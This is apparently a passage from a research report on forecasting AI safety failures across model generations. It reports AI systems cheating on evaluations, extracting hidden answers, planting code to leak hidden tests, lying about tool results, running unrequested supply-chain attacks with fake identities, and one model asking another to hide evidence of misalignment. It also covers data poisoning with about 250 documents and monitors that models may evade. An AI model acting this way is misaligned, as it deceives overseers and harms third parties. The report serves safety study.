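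*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) suggests that better estimates for individual queries could improve the larger forecast. These estimates could replace the exact sentences and keywords that Jones and colleagues mostly relied on.

### When users don't behave like the test

Jones and colleagues drew their test queries and simulated deployment queries from the same pool, but real users may ask different things. Suppose one real query in 1,000 is of a kind the test left out, and the model fails on 1% of those. That adds one failure per 100,000 queries, or 10,000 in a billion, and no extrapolation from the test would predict them.

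Angell and colleagues found that harmless rewrites of a query could change its elicitation probability by several orders of magnitude. But by applying extreme value theory to a whole set of queries, they could still predict the average and worst risk on queries they had held back. A varied sample of queries can therefore be more informative than relying on any single query.

The sample still has to resemble real use. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) estimates how often models give extremely long or repetitive answers by splitting a rare event into more common stages. In a made-up example, a researcher keeps the 10% of prompts that produce the longest answers, generates similar prompts whose answers are at least as long, and keeps the top 10% again. After three rounds, the remaining prompts represent 0.1³, or one in 1,000,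 of the original distribution. But the prompts come from a mathematical procedure for choosing tokens, not from users, and the estimates varied substantially with the choice of procedure. Eshra and colleagues warn that their results do not estimate how often the behaviour occurs in real use.

Attackers are a harder problem because they change their queries in response to the model. They can also repeat a query that nearly always fails. If a query's elicitation probability is one in 1,000, an attacker who sends it 1,000 times has a 63% chance of getting the harmful answer at least once.

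### From one model to its successor

The method of Jones and colleagues uses a model's behavior on a smaller number of queries to predict how the same model will behave on a larger number. To forecast its successor's behavior, we also have to assume something about how the elicitation probabilities will change.

If the successor has been trained but not released, the developer can measure its elicitation probabilities and only has to assume that people will use it much as they used the old model. Before training, the forecaster has to predict K and c as well. Jones and colleagues fitted each model separately and didn't test whether the constants for one model predict those for the next.

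A trend in the average failure rate may not be enough to forecast the number of failures, because training can fix common failures without affecting rare ones. Suppose 100 of a model's 1,000 failures occur on ordinary queries and 900 on very unusual ones. New training removes 90% of the failures on ordinary queries and none of the others, which leaves 910, or 2,730 if use triples. A developer who tested only ordinary queries would see a tenfold improvement and might forecast 1,000 × 0.1 × 3 = 300.

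### Predictions that OpenAI checked after release

Williams and colleagues at OpenAI have tested forecasts of a new model's behaviour against its behaviour in real use. They take recent conversations with the current model, remove its last reply, and have the unreleased model write a new one. Another model then checks the new replies for 20 kinds of misbehaviour. Because the prompts come from real conversations, the new model is much less likely to recognise them as a test.

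They registered their first forecasts for GPT-5.4 on 6 March 2026, before its release. After the release they improved the simulation and registered new forecasts, but nobody on the team had yet looked at the results from real use. Here are some of the revised forecasts, in cases per 100,000 replies:

| Misbehaviour | Previous model, GPT-5.2 | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | Measured for GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
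| Lying about tool results | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Help with violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Asking needless questions instead of doing the task | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |
| Hateful content | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Presenting made-up facts as true | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

Calculator hacking is when a model uses the web browser as a calculator while acting as though it had run a search. The forecast for how often this would happen was too low by a factor of 21. Over a billion replies, the forecast would have been 17,000 cases, when the actual number would have been 352,000.

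Most of the errors were far smaller, and the published figures give a median error of about 1.5× across all 20 categories, with 15 forecasts within a factor of two. But a forecast of no change from GPT-5.2's rates also has a median error of about 1.5×, with 13 categories within a factor of two. In the registered statistical comparison, the simulation did not beat this no-change forecast overall (p = 0.66).

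The simulation was more useful when rates changed. It was closer than the no-change forecast in eight of the 11 categories where the rate rose or fell by at least 1.5×. Williams and colleagues also compared it with OpenAI's usual test, which uses difficult prompts that earlier models had handled badly. Across three releases, rates of disallowed content changed by at least 1.5× in 13 cases. The simulation correctly predicted the direction of 12 of these changes, and the difficult prompts seven. Three of the difficult prompts' six misses were for extremist content, where those prompts had produced no failures in any of the models and so couldn't predict a rise or a fall. The researchers made only the GPT-5.4 forecasts before knowing the results. They simulated the earlier releases afterwards.

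To find the source of the errors, the researchers had GPT-5.4 rewrite replies in its own real conversations. The rates should have matched those in actual use, but some were far off. The researchers suspect this was mainly because the simulation ran the model through different software. Without that problem, the largest error would have been about 2.5×. For these releases, changes in what users asked therefore caused much less error than the unrealistic simulation did.

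Forecasts based on public WildChat conversations, gathered in 2023 and 2024, had an average error of 2.44×, compared with 1.75× for those based on recent ChatGPT conversations. This result is encouraging for outside researchers, who can't see OpenAI's data, but the comparison covers only ordinary chat and fairly common failures. A new model that can use new tools could change people's behaviour much more.

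Coding agents are harder to simulate because their actions depend on files and services that keep changing. Williams and colleagues used a language model to imitate the responses of the agents' tools, and gave it the original code and records of past responses. When a second model was shown a real session and a simulated one and asked which was real, it chose the simulated one 49.5% of the time, close to chance. The team used this method on 120,000 sessions with GPT-5.4 to forecast how GPT-5.5 would behave inside OpenAI. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports that GPT-5.5 was more misaligned in most categories in the simulation, but gives no measurements from real use to check that forecast.

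According to the same page, the method can't be expected to measure misbehaviour rarer than one in 200,000 messages. A failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations would occur about 100 times in a billion, but a simulation of a million conversations would have only about a 10% chance of including even one case. Williams and colleagues suggest sampling more of the conversations likely to go wrong and then correcting for the bias, much as in importance sampling. That could help with failures that old conversations can trigger, but not with those that appear only when people use a new model in new ways.

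## How have forecasts fared across released model generations?

OpenAI registered its GPT-5.4 forecasts before anyone on the team had seen the results. Hardly anyone else has published a number for a safety property of a coming model and later checked it. For most released models, you have to reconstruct the forecast by extending the trend that people could see at the time, then compare it with what someone later measured. A reconstruction is weaker evidence than a published forecast because whoever makes it already knows the result and can choose a trend that fits.

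### A contest with one question about robustness

Some forecasts published in advance come from a contest that Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning researcher at Berkeley, set up with his research group in August 2021. Forecasters on the platform Hypermind predicted the best score any AI system would reach on four benchmarks by 30 June of 2022, 2023, 2024 and 2025. Three measured capability: MATH (competition problems), MMLU (multiple-choice exams) and Something Something v2 (recognising what happens in a video).

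The fourth was the only one related to safety. It measures how often a classifier still labels pictures correctly after an attacker has altered them to fool it. The pictures come from CIFAR-10, a set of small images of animals and vehicles. The attacker may change each colour value by at most 8 on a scale of 0 to 255, which is hard for a person to see.

| Benchmark | Forecast for June 2022 | Result | Difference in points |
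|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 12.7% | 50.3% | +37.6 |
| MMLU | 57.1% | 67.5% | +10.4 |
| Something Something v2 | 73.0% | 75.3% | +2.3 |
| CIFAR-10 under attack | 70.4% | 66.6% | −3.8 |

The MATH and MMLU results were outside the forecasters' 90% ranges. Robustness was the only benchmark to fall short of its forecast, and Steinhardt found it somewhat worrying that progress seemed fast on capabilities and slow on safety properties.

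As a Fermi estimate, though, the robustness forecast was very good. It implied a failure rate of 29.6% and the real rate was 33.4%, so it was off by a factor of 1.13. The forecasters expected a few points of progress and got almost none. (One of the leading models of 2021 had already scored 66.1%, according to CodeSOTA's *Adversarial Robustness*, a table of published results.)

The MATH miss was much larger, and it depended heavily on the closing date. The result from Minerva, a Google model trained on a large amount of mathematical text, came out on the day the forecasts resolved. The best score before then was about 7%, so the forecast of 12.7% would have been too high if the contest had closed one day earlier.

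In later years, the gap between capabilities and robustness widened. The 2021 forecasts for MATH were 21% for 2023, 31% for 2024 and 52% for 2025. The actual score was 69.6% in 2023, and by 2025 the best models scored over 97% on a 500-problem subset. On CIFAR-10 under attack, CodeSOTA lists 70.7% and 71.1% for two models from 2023. A scaling study by Bartoldson and colleagues (2024) reached 74%, and the RobustBench leaderboard has since reached about 75%. Over four years, the failure rate on MATH fell from 93% to under 3%, a factor of more than 30, while the failure rate on CIFAR-10 under attack fell by a factor of about 1.3.

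Robustness did lag on this benchmark, possibly in part because the benchmark has a low ceiling. Bartoldson and colleagues fitted scaling laws that level off at about 90%, and estimated that people would level off there too, because some of the altered pictures no longer show what their labels say. It would be a mistake to extend the result from picture classifiers to language models. OpenAI's *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra* describes Astra as significantly more robust than GPT-5.6 Sol to prompt injection, an attack that hides instructions in material the model reads.

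### Checking the reasons as well as the total

After the first year's misses, Steinhardt published his own forecasts for June 2023 with his reasons, including the sources of improvement he expected. The forecasts did well, with the MATH result at the 41st percentile of his forecast and the MMLU result at the 66th (Steinhardt 2023, *AI forecasting two years in*). Listing the sources also let him check whether the improvement had come from them.

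For MATH he had thought it easy to imagine a gain of 14 points, mostly from three things: better ways of combining many answers to the same question, more fine-tuning data, and better prompts for step-by-step reasoning. The gain was about 18 points, which he later divided up roughly like this:

| Source of the gain | Points |
|---|---|
| Training the model on worked solutions set out step by step | +8 |
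| A larger model | +5 |
| A better balance between model size and training data | +4 |
| More training data overall | +2 |
| Less fine-tuning on mathematics than Minerva had | −1 |

These are his guesses, since nobody outside OpenAI could inspect GPT-4 to check them. Many of these sources of improvement were on his original list, and he thought their sizes were plausibly close to his predictions. But he had forgotten that new models would also train on more data, and he had expected only some of the listed improvements to happen, when most of them did. The main exception was a better way of combining answers. One existed and was worth about 10 points, but the contest rules excluded it because of the data it used.

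He had also forgotten that a new model can improve in one respect and get worse in another, a lesson that applies directly to safety.

Other published forecasts have both underestimated and overestimated AI progress, so there is no fixed direction in which to correct. Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk tournament* reports on a 2022 tournament in which AI experts gave a probability of 21.4% to the MATH score that AI later reached, and 25% to the MMLU score. Superforecasters, who have strong records on general questions, gave 9.3% and 7.2%. They also gave 2.3% to the gold-medal performance that AI reached at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. *AI 2027*, by contrast, overestimated the pace of progress. AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (2026), in which the forecasters graded their own predictions,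 found that quantitative measures had moved at about 65% of the predicted pace. At that rate, progress they expected within a year would take about 18 months.

### Trends that changed direction

The forecasts of capability were wrong about speed. Some safety trends have been harder to forecast because the direction itself changed.

*Inverse Scaling* (McKenzie, Lyzhov and colleagues, 2023) describes a contest to find tasks on which larger language models do worse than smaller ones. It had a prize pool of $250,000 and drew 99 submissions. Eleven won third prizes, and none met the criteria for a higher one. The organisers tested the submissions on models whose training compute ranged from about 10^18 to 10^23 operations. They also used private models from Anthropic and DeepMind, so that nobody could win by finding the quirks of a single public model series.

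In one winning task, the model has to repeat a sentence exactly, including a typo such as "prios" for "priors". Small models usually copy the typo, and larger ones more often correct it. People find the task trivial, and human checkers agreed with every answer in the sample they saw. In another winning task, which tests prompt injection, the prompt tells the model to ignore any instructions in the text that follows, and that text contains one.

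McKenzie and colleagues proposed four causes:

- The model prefers a sequence it has memorised to what the prompt says.
- It imitates bad reasoning in its training data.
- It does an easier task that resembles the real one.
- Correct examples in the prompt happen to suggest a wrong rule.

Anyone who extended these trends in 2022 would have forecast that the next, larger model would do worse again. This reconstructed forecast was soon tested. Wei, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Inverse scaling can become U-shaped*, ran the eleven tasks on Google's PaLM models, the largest of which had used about 4.5 times as much training compute as any model in the original results. Performance still fell steadily with size on only four tasks. On six it fell and then rose, and on one it rose throughout. The earlier models had covered a 100,000-fold range of compute, but a further increase of about 4.5-fold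 was enough to make the forecast wrong for seven of the eleven tasks.

Wei and colleagues suggest an explanation, which they call speculative, based on the easier "distractor" task. Suppose each question has two possible answers. A model that does the distractor task gets the question wrong, one that does the real task gets it right, and one that does neither guesses.

| Model | Falls for the distractor | Does the real task | Guesses | Accuracy |
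|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 10% | 0% | 90% | 45% |
| Medium | 50% | 5% | 45% | 27.5% |
| Large | 30% | 60% | 10% | 65% |

A forecaster who had only the small and medium models and extended the fall in log-odds would predict about 15% accuracy for the large one. They could not predict the turn from the two measured accuracies alone. The 5% success rate at the real task is a sign of it, but they would have to measure that rate separately.

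The reversals were only partial on several of the six tasks, including the one about copying errors, where the largest PaLM model was still no better than the smallest. A forecast that the next model would be worse than the small ones would have been right on those tasks, even though a forecast of the slope was wrong. PaLM was also a different series with only four sizes, so some of the change may be due to its training. The organisers had picked eleven tasks out of 99 because performance fell with size, so chance probably exaggerated a few of the falls, a problem that the results from the private models only partly reduce.

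The prompt mattered about as much as the size of the model. When Wei and colleagues added one solved example to the prompt, performance no longer fell steadily with model size on any of the four remaining tasks. It became U-shaped on three, first falling and then rising, and flat on the fourth. A forecast of performance on such a task therefore has to specify the prompt as well as the model.

For safety, a trend that improves and then worsens is more dangerous than the reverse. McKenzie and colleagues found that performance on the prompt-injection task first improved with scale and then deteriorated. Someone who had measured only small models would have forecast that the problem was going away.

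Larger models can do worse on particular questions even as their average score rises. *Brevity Constraints Reverse Performance Hierarchies in Language Models* (2026) found 115 such problems across several benchmarks, making up between 3.9% and 11.3% of each. On these problems, Llama models with up to 13 billion parameters scored 48–68%, while those with 70 billion or more scored 41–54%. This comparison somewhat exaggerates the effect, because the problems were selected as ones where larger models did worse. Reasoning for longer can also make the same model less accurate on some tasks, as *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* (2025) shows.

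### A share of the data or a number of documents?

A forecast can also fail because it holds the wrong quantity constant, even if it uses the right trend for every input. The clearest example is a data-poisoning study by Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute.

Poisoning means slipping documents into a model's training data to plant a hidden behaviour. Earlier research generally assumed that the attacker controls some percentage of the data. If success depends on that percentage, larger models should be harder to poison, because developers train them on more text and the attacker has to supply more documents to reach the same percentage.

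Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*. They trained models with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters, each on an amount of text proportional to its size. The planted behaviour was a harmless one, producing gibberish in response to a trigger phrase. About 250 poisoned documents were enough to plant it at every size, although the largest model had trained on more than 20 times as much text as the smallest.

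The two assumptions give very different forecasts:

| Training data, relative to the smallest model | Documents needed if the share is constant | Documents needed if the number is constant |
|---|---|---|
| 1× | 250 | 250 |
| 20× | 5,000 | 250 |
| 1,000× | 250,000 | 250 |

At 20 times the data, the constant-share forecast was too high by a factor of about 20. The last row is not a published measurement, and the researchers leave open whether the pattern holds for much larger models or for more harmful behaviours. Still, the new assumption reverses the earlier conclusion that more training data protects the developer, because the attacker's work stays the same while the attacker's documents become a smaller part of what the developer has to search.

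The same question arises for any forecast based on the mix of training data. If a developer trains on more text but keeps the same safety examples, a forecaster who thinks their share of the data matters would expect them to have much less effect, while one who thinks their number matters would expect about the same effect. The poisoning result is a reason to consider the view that number matters, though a model may learn a rare trigger phrase from a few documents far more easily than it learns a general habit.

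### Hallucinations in OpenAI's reasoning models

OpenAI's early reasoning models seemed to be making things up slightly less often. OpenAI reported that on PersonQA, a set of questions about public figures, o1 gave false answers 16% of the time and the smaller o3-mini 15%. The obvious forecast for o3 was about 15%. No one seems to have published that forecast, so it is another reconstruction.

OpenAI's *o3 and o4-mini System Card* (2025) reported 33% for o3 and 48% for the smaller o4-mini. The o3 forecast would have been too low by a factor of 2.2.

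OpenAI's explanation was that o3 makes more claims overall, so it makes more correct ones as well as more false ones. The published accuracy figures support this up to a point. The share of correct answers rose from 47% for o1 to 59% for o3. If both rates are shares of all the questions, o1 attempted 63% of them and o3 attempted 92%. Among attempted questions, the share with false answers rose from 25% to 36%:

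o1: 63% × 25% = 16%

o3: 92% × 36% = 33%.

Each factor grew by a little over 1.4×. Answering more often therefore accounts for about half of the rise on a logarithmic scale, and the rest comes from the model being wrong more often when it answers. OpenAI said it needed more research to understand the cause. The most likely cause is a change in training, since the company had greatly expanded reinforcement learning for o3, but it hasn't published a comparison that would show this.

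False claims then became less common with GPT-5, which OpenAI trained partly to reduce them. According to the *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), the share of factual claims containing an error was 65% lower for the reasoning version than for o3, on prompts typical of ChatGPT. A forecaster who expected the error rate to double again, as it had from o1 to o3 on PersonQA, would have predicted nearly six times the actual rate. But the ChatGPT prompts are quite different from PersonQA questions, so we can't infer GPT-5's PersonQA score from the size of this fall.

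Since then the trend has become less clear. In real ChatGPT use, made-up facts became somewhat more common between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, although OpenAI's simulation had predicted a decrease. Across these releases, the rate has gone up, down and up again, on three different tests. Someone forecasting the next model would do better to start from the latest measurement and allow a factor of two in each direction than to extrapolate a trend from these results.

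### Attacks outside the task

The largest recent surprise concerns how often models go beyond what the user has authorised. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) runs cyber evaluations in which a model has to hack a simulated network to find a hidden string, while staying within a defined scope and following set rules. AISI also records how often models cheat by breaking those rules or getting round the intended task.

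Those rates were steady for three releases. According to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*, GPT-5.4 cheated in 67 of 475 runs (14.1%), GPT-5.5 in 11.4%, and GPT-5.6 Sol in 12.6%. With about 475 runs, a rate near 14% has a margin of error of roughly 3 percentage points, so the underlying rate may not have changed. A forecast that both successors would cheat at GPT-5.4's rate would have been within a factor of 1.25 of the measured rates.

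OpenAI's evidence pointed towards an improvement with GPT-6 Astra. Flags for serious misbehaviour on simulated coding tasks had halved. In another OpenAI test, Sol went beyond the authorised target 48% of the time and Astra never did, according to Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*.

On 28 September 2026, AISI published a result in the opposite direction. It measured how often models carry out a supply-chain attack that nobody asked for. Such an attack tampers with software that other programs depend on, which harms everyone who installs it. The Next Web (2026) reports in *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* that Sol completed an attack on targets outside its scope in 6.3% of runs, and Astra in 29.2%.

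AISI tested a pre-release version of Astra in a fully simulated environment, with OpenAI's cyber classifiers switched off. The rates therefore measure what the model does when nothing blocks it, not how often a customer's agent will attack someone.

Applying OpenAI's halving to Sol's 6.3% gives a forecast of about 3% for Astra, which is too low by a factor of nine. A forecast of no change would have been too low by a factor of 4.6. Both forecasts are reconstructions that nobody could have made in advance from public data, because the two models' rates were published together. The number of runs may also have been small. If it was the same for both models, the percentages are consistent with as few as 48 runs each, with 3 attacks by Sol and 14 by Astra. With so few runs, Sol's true rate could be as high as 17% and Astra's as low as 17%, though the two rates would still be unlikely to be equal.

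It is hard to say how much of the rise comes from Astra attempting attacks more often, because Astra is also a much more skilled hacker than Sol and so more likely to complete the attacks it attempts. If both models attempted an attack in 29.2% of runs, and Astra always succeeded while Sol succeeded 22% of the time, Sol would complete attacks in about 6.3% of runs and skill would explain the whole difference. AISI describes Astra as conducting this kind of activity more frequently, which suggests that skill isn't the whole explanation. Socket adds that in independent tests Astra also created fake identities while targeting maintainers of open-source software, which is hard to attribute to carelessness about scope.

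OpenAI's results could still be correct. A model trained to respect the boundaries that its developer's tests check may not show the same restraint toward kinds of targets those tests leave out. Even a large improvement on one test of overreach may therefore be a poor guide for forecasting results on another.

### Why the forecasts missed

These cases, with the worst of OpenAI's GPT-5.4 forecasts added, suggest four main causes. Some of the assignments are judgement calls.

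| Case | Published in advance? | Forecast | Measured | Size of miss | Main cause |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH score, 2022 | Yes | 12.7% | 50.3% | 4× | Changed training recipe |
| Failures on CIFAR-10 under attack, 2022 | Yes | 29.6% | 33.4% | 1.1× | Wrong constant (rate of progress) |
| Inverse Scaling Prize tasks | No | All 11 keep getting worse | 4 did | Wrong direction for 7 | Too few points |
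| Documents needed for poisoning at 20× the data | No | 5,000 | 250 | 20× | Wrong constant |
| False answers on PersonQA, o3 | No | 15% | 33% | 2.2× | Changed training recipe |
| False claims, GPT-5 relative to o3 | No | 2× | 0.35× | 6× | Changed training recipe, and a changed test |
| Calculator hacking, GPT-5.4 | Yes | 1.7 per 100,000 | 35.2 per 100,000 | 21× | Changed test |
| Out-of-scope attacks, GPT-6 Astra | No | 3% | 29.2% | 9× | Changed test, perhaps also the recipe |

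The prize tasks count as "too few points" because, although the organisers tested dozens of models, none was large enough to be past the size at which the trend turned. Testing more small models would not have helped. The proposed power law for evaluation awareness had a similar weakness, because it covered few model families and failed when other researchers added more. Nobody has established the cause of Astra's lower monitorability, so that case doesn't belong under any heading yet.

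Forecasters can at least check beforehand for a wrong constant or a changed test. The poisoning assumption could have been tested directly on models that cost little to train, but no one had done so at this scale. The calculator-hacking forecast went wrong largely because the simulation used different software from the real product. A changed training recipe is harder for outsiders to anticipate, because they usually learn of it only when the model comes out, if at all. It can also push the error in either direction. Reinforcement learning probably raised o3's rate of false answers, while a deliberate effort in training lowered GPT-5's.

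Eight cases are far too few to estimate how common each cause is. Five are reconstructions, four concern a single developer, and two don't measure a language model's safety (one is a mathematics score and the other is the robustness of image classifiers). They are also included because their results surprised people. The steady cheating rates from GPT-5.4 to Sol would have been easy to forecast, so we can learn little from them about why forecasts fail.

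This selection makes forecasting look less accurate than it is. The median miss is about 6× among the seven cases with a numerical forecast, but it was about 1.5× across OpenAI's full set of revised GPT-5.4 forecasts, which includes unsurprising kinds of misbehaviour as well as surprising ones.

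## How should a forecast be checked, and what decisions can rest on it?

Reconstructed forecasts always leave some doubt, so a fair check has to begin before anyone measures the new model. The forecaster preregisters the forecast by publishing the number, its range and the rules for judging it.

### What to write down in advance

The registration should specify everything that could later affect whether the forecast is judged correct. For the coding agent described earlier, it would list the 1,000 tasks, the prompts and tools, the version of the grading software, the forecast of 1.0% and the range of 0.4% to 2.3%. It would also specify which version of the new model the forecast covers, since a developer may have one with safeguards and one without.

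Canale's protocol adds some items that are easy to forget, such as when to stop collecting data, how to treat zeros, and what to do if the plan has to change. Zeros need a rule because failure rates are usually best scored on a logarithmic scale, and zero has no logarithm. A simple rule is to count zero failures as half a failure, so that 0 in 1,000 becomes 0.05%. Changes of plan do little harm if the forecaster reports them. In the reanalysis of the Pythia classifiers, the registered code calculated one set of intervals for the main task only, so Canale later calculated them for the other tasks with the same functions and reported the change.

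A forecast should be checked on a model larger than any in the fit. Until that model exists, a forecaster can practise the check by leaving out the largest model already measured, as Canale did with the classifiers. The 95% interval from a line fitted to the seven smaller sizes contained the cost of correcting the largest. But this was an easy test, because the costs were so scattered that the interval extended roughly fourfold in each direction.

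Forecasters should also state what they assume the developer will do. If a forecast of 9% prompts the developer to change the training and the rate comes out at 2%, the forecast was useful but scores badly. Registering "9% if the training recipe stays the same" avoids this problem, but that forecast can't be tested if the recipe changes.

### Scoring against a baseline

Suppose a developer's last two models misbehaved on 9% and then 6% of test tasks. A forecaster extends the trend, multiplying by two thirds again, and predicts 4% for the next model. The measured rate is 9%. On a logarithmic scale, the error is

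|log₁₀(4 ÷ 9)| = 0.35,

while a forecast of no change from 6% has an error of

|log₁₀(6 ÷ 9)| = 0.18.

The trend forecast was wrong by a factor of 2.25 and the "no change" baseline by a factor of 1.5, so the baseline was more accurate. By this score, a forecast of 0.1% for a true rate of 0.2% is as wrong as a forecast of 10% for a true rate of 20%, which suits rare failures. An overestimate and an underestimate by the same factor also score the same. A safety forecaster should therefore report the direction of the error too, because an underestimate can leave a developer unprepared.

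One comparison could easily be luck, so a forecaster needs to score several properties. Here are two more invented ones alongside the first:

| Failure | Last model | Trend forecast | Measured | Trend's error | No-change error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misbehaviour on test tasks | 6% | 4% | 9% | 0.35 | 0.18 |
| Obeying hidden instructions | 20% | 10% | 8% | 0.10 | 0.40 |
| Made-up facts | 3% | 2% | 2.5% | 0.10 | 0.08 |
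| Average | | | | 0.18 | 0.22 |

The trend forecast is less accurate than "no change" on two of the three properties, but its average error is lower because "no change" missed the one large improvement. Counting wins and averaging errors can therefore favor different forecasts, so the forecaster has to state in the registration which measure will be used.

### Do the ranges hold?

A 90% range should contain the measured value nine times out of ten. With 20 forecasts, we would expect about 18 ranges to contain it, and 15 or fewer would do so only about 4% of the time if the ranges were as good as claimed. Ten forecasts are much less informative, because someone whose "90%" ranges really contain the measured value only 60% of the time will still get eight or more right about one time in six.

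These figures assume that the forecasts succeed or fail independently. Twenty forecasts about one new model all depend on its training recipe and perhaps on the same test software, so one surprise can make many of them wrong. Five forecasts for each of four releases would be a better test.

Counting only hits would also reward absurdly wide ranges. A standard remedy is to score each range by its width plus a penalty for missing, with lower scores being better. For a 90% range, the penalty is 20 times the distance by which the range missed. Width and distance are both measured in log₁₀ units here. In the example above, a range of 3× either side of 4% runs from 1.3% to 12%. It contains the measured 9%, so its score is just its width, log₁₀ 9, or 0.95. A range of 1.5× either side runs from 2.7% to 6% and has a width of 0.35, but it misses by a factor of 1.5, which adds 20 × 0.18 for a total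 of 3.9. If the measured rate had been 5%, the narrow range would have scored better.

A forecaster can check the statistical method earlier than this by simulating data with a known exponent and counting how often the calculated intervals contain it. When Canale did this for the classifier study, 95% intervals from one common method contained the exponent only 90–92% of the time. Canale used another method, whose intervals contained it 93–96% of the time. A forecaster can't learn from such simulations how often a new training recipe will break the trend.

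### How precisely can you know an exponent?

A forecast's range depends largely on the uncertainty in its scaling exponent, which the forecaster can estimate before measuring anything. Suppose there are m model sizes, evenly spaced on a logarithmic axis over R factors of ten. According to Canale's protocol, the 95% interval for the exponent extends on each side by

t × σ ÷ √[(2.303R)² × m(m + 1) ÷ (12(m − 1))].

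σ is the scatter of the measurements around the line, in natural logarithms, so 0.11 means they typically fall about 11% from the line. The multiplier t comes from a statistical table and is larger for fewer sizes. Five sizes spanning a factor of 100 give 3.18σ ÷ 3.64, or 0.87σ.

| Sizes | Range of sizes | Half-width of interval | Scatter that allows ±0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 10× | 7.8σ | 0.013 |
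| 5 | 100× | 0.87σ | 0.11 |
| 7 | 100× | 0.63σ | 0.16 |
| 8 | 160× | 0.52σ | 0.19 |

The first row, calculated with the same formula, applies to an outsider who can compare only three released models. To know the exponent to within 0.1, they would have to measure each model's failure rate to within about 1%, which is infeasible for most safety properties.

An error of 0.1 in the exponent makes a forecast wrong by 1.3× over a tenfold extrapolation and 1.6× over a hundredfold one. An error of 0.3 makes it wrong by 2× and 4×. To stay within 3× when starting from a well-measured model, the exponent can be off by 0.48 over a tenfold step but only 0.24 over a hundredfold one. With five model sizes spanning a hundredfold range, that allows a scatter of about 0.55 for the tenfold step and 0.27 for the hundredfold one. A forecast one generation ahead can therefore rest on quite noisy measurements,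 provided the trend is really a straight line.

### One model, three time horizons

When we score a forecast, we assume that the measurement is much more accurate than the forecast, but sometimes it isn't. In June 2026, METR (2026) tried to measure the time horizon of GPT-5.6 Sol, which cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested with the same agent software. In one task, Sol extracted hidden source code that gave away the expected answer. In another, it planted code in its intermediate submissions to reveal information about the hidden tests.

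The result depends on how METR scores those attempts:

| Treatment of cheating | Time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | over 270 hours | none given |

A forecast of 20 hours would have an error of 0.25 on the first row, 0.55 on the second and at least 1.13 on the third, so the same forecast could be good or terrible depending on the row. Leaving out the cheating left METR with no data on several of the long tasks that are most informative about a long time horizon, so it isn't a neutral choice.

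Registering METR's usual rule would have settled which row counted, but it would not have made the measurement accurate. METR considers none of the three figures robust, and even the narrowest interval covers a factor of eight.

After the measurement failed, METR still had to judge whether Sol could fully automate AI research. It relied on other benchmark scores supplied by OpenAI and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities, and concluded that Sol was not significantly beyond the state of the art. Relying on the trend was reasonable, but it means METR's conclusion can't count as evidence that the trend held.

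METR also discloses that OpenAI reviewed the post and had the legal right to block conclusions that relied on non-public information. METR says it changed no conclusions because of the review, but that the public shouldn't treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight. Anyone who wants an independent check on a forecast should find out beforehand whether the evaluator is free to publish an unwelcome result.

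### Evaluators that fall behind

Even if the test and the grader stay the same, they may not measure every model equally well. Suppose two models both misbehave on 4% of tasks, and the second is ten times larger than the first. If the same monitor catches 90% of the first model's failures but only 60% of the second's, the measured rates are 3.6% and 2.4%. This gives a scaling exponent of −0.18 when the true exponent is zero.

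If the monitor is upgraded for each generation, a measured rise could come from better detection. Canale recommends using one evaluator that stays fixed and another that becomes stronger along with the model. The difference between the exponents measured with each shows how much of the trend comes from the evaluator.

The developer can also plant known failures and count how many the monitor catches. If it catches 60%, dividing the measured 2.4% by 0.6 recovers the true 4%. But planted failures may be easier to catch than natural ones, in which case the corrected figure would still be too low. If nobody knows what share the monitor catches, the measured rate is at best a lower bound on the true rate, and only if there are no false alarms.

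METR's post on Sol describes a harder case, in which the model learns to evade the monitor. METR found it reassuring that Sol's misbehaviour was fairly overt and that OpenAI had caught it, because this suggested OpenAI would also catch something worse. METR could become more worried if future models showed much less misbehaviour, since those models might have learned to avoid detection. OpenAI had already reported incidents in which the model tried to get another instance to conceal evidence of misalignment. A forecast of how often a model will misbehave should therefore come with a forecast of the share of planted failures that the monitor will catch.

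### Scores that mostly measure capability

Some safety scores improve mainly because models become more capable. For example, a model can do better on a truthfulness test simply by knowing more answers. Canale notes that many safety benchmarks correlate highly with capability and recommends reporting the trend that remains after controlling for capability.

In an invented example, earlier models lie close to the line

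safety score = 20 + 0.8 × capability score.

The next model's capability rises from 60 to 75, so the line predicts that its safety score will rise from 68 to 80. The measured score is 78, which is ten points higher than before but two points lower than capability alone would suggest. A forecaster who predicted 79 was off by one point, but may have forecast only the effect of the rise in capability. The line's prediction is therefore a useful second baseline, alongside "no change".

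A better-designed test can separate honesty from accuracy directly. Canale cites the MASK benchmark, which compares a model's statements with its beliefs. On that benchmark, accuracy rises with scale but honesty does not.

### Forecasts in law and company policy

Some developers have already agreed to make forecasts by signing the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), which describes how providers can meet the EU AI Act's duties for models that pose systemic risk. Signing is voluntary, but the Commission and the AI Board have confirmed that the code is an adequate way to show compliance. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to enforce the Act's rules for general-purpose models (Martino Lena, *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices Behind Frontier Labs’ Safety Claims*, 2026). It can demand documents, run its own evaluations and request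 corrective measures.

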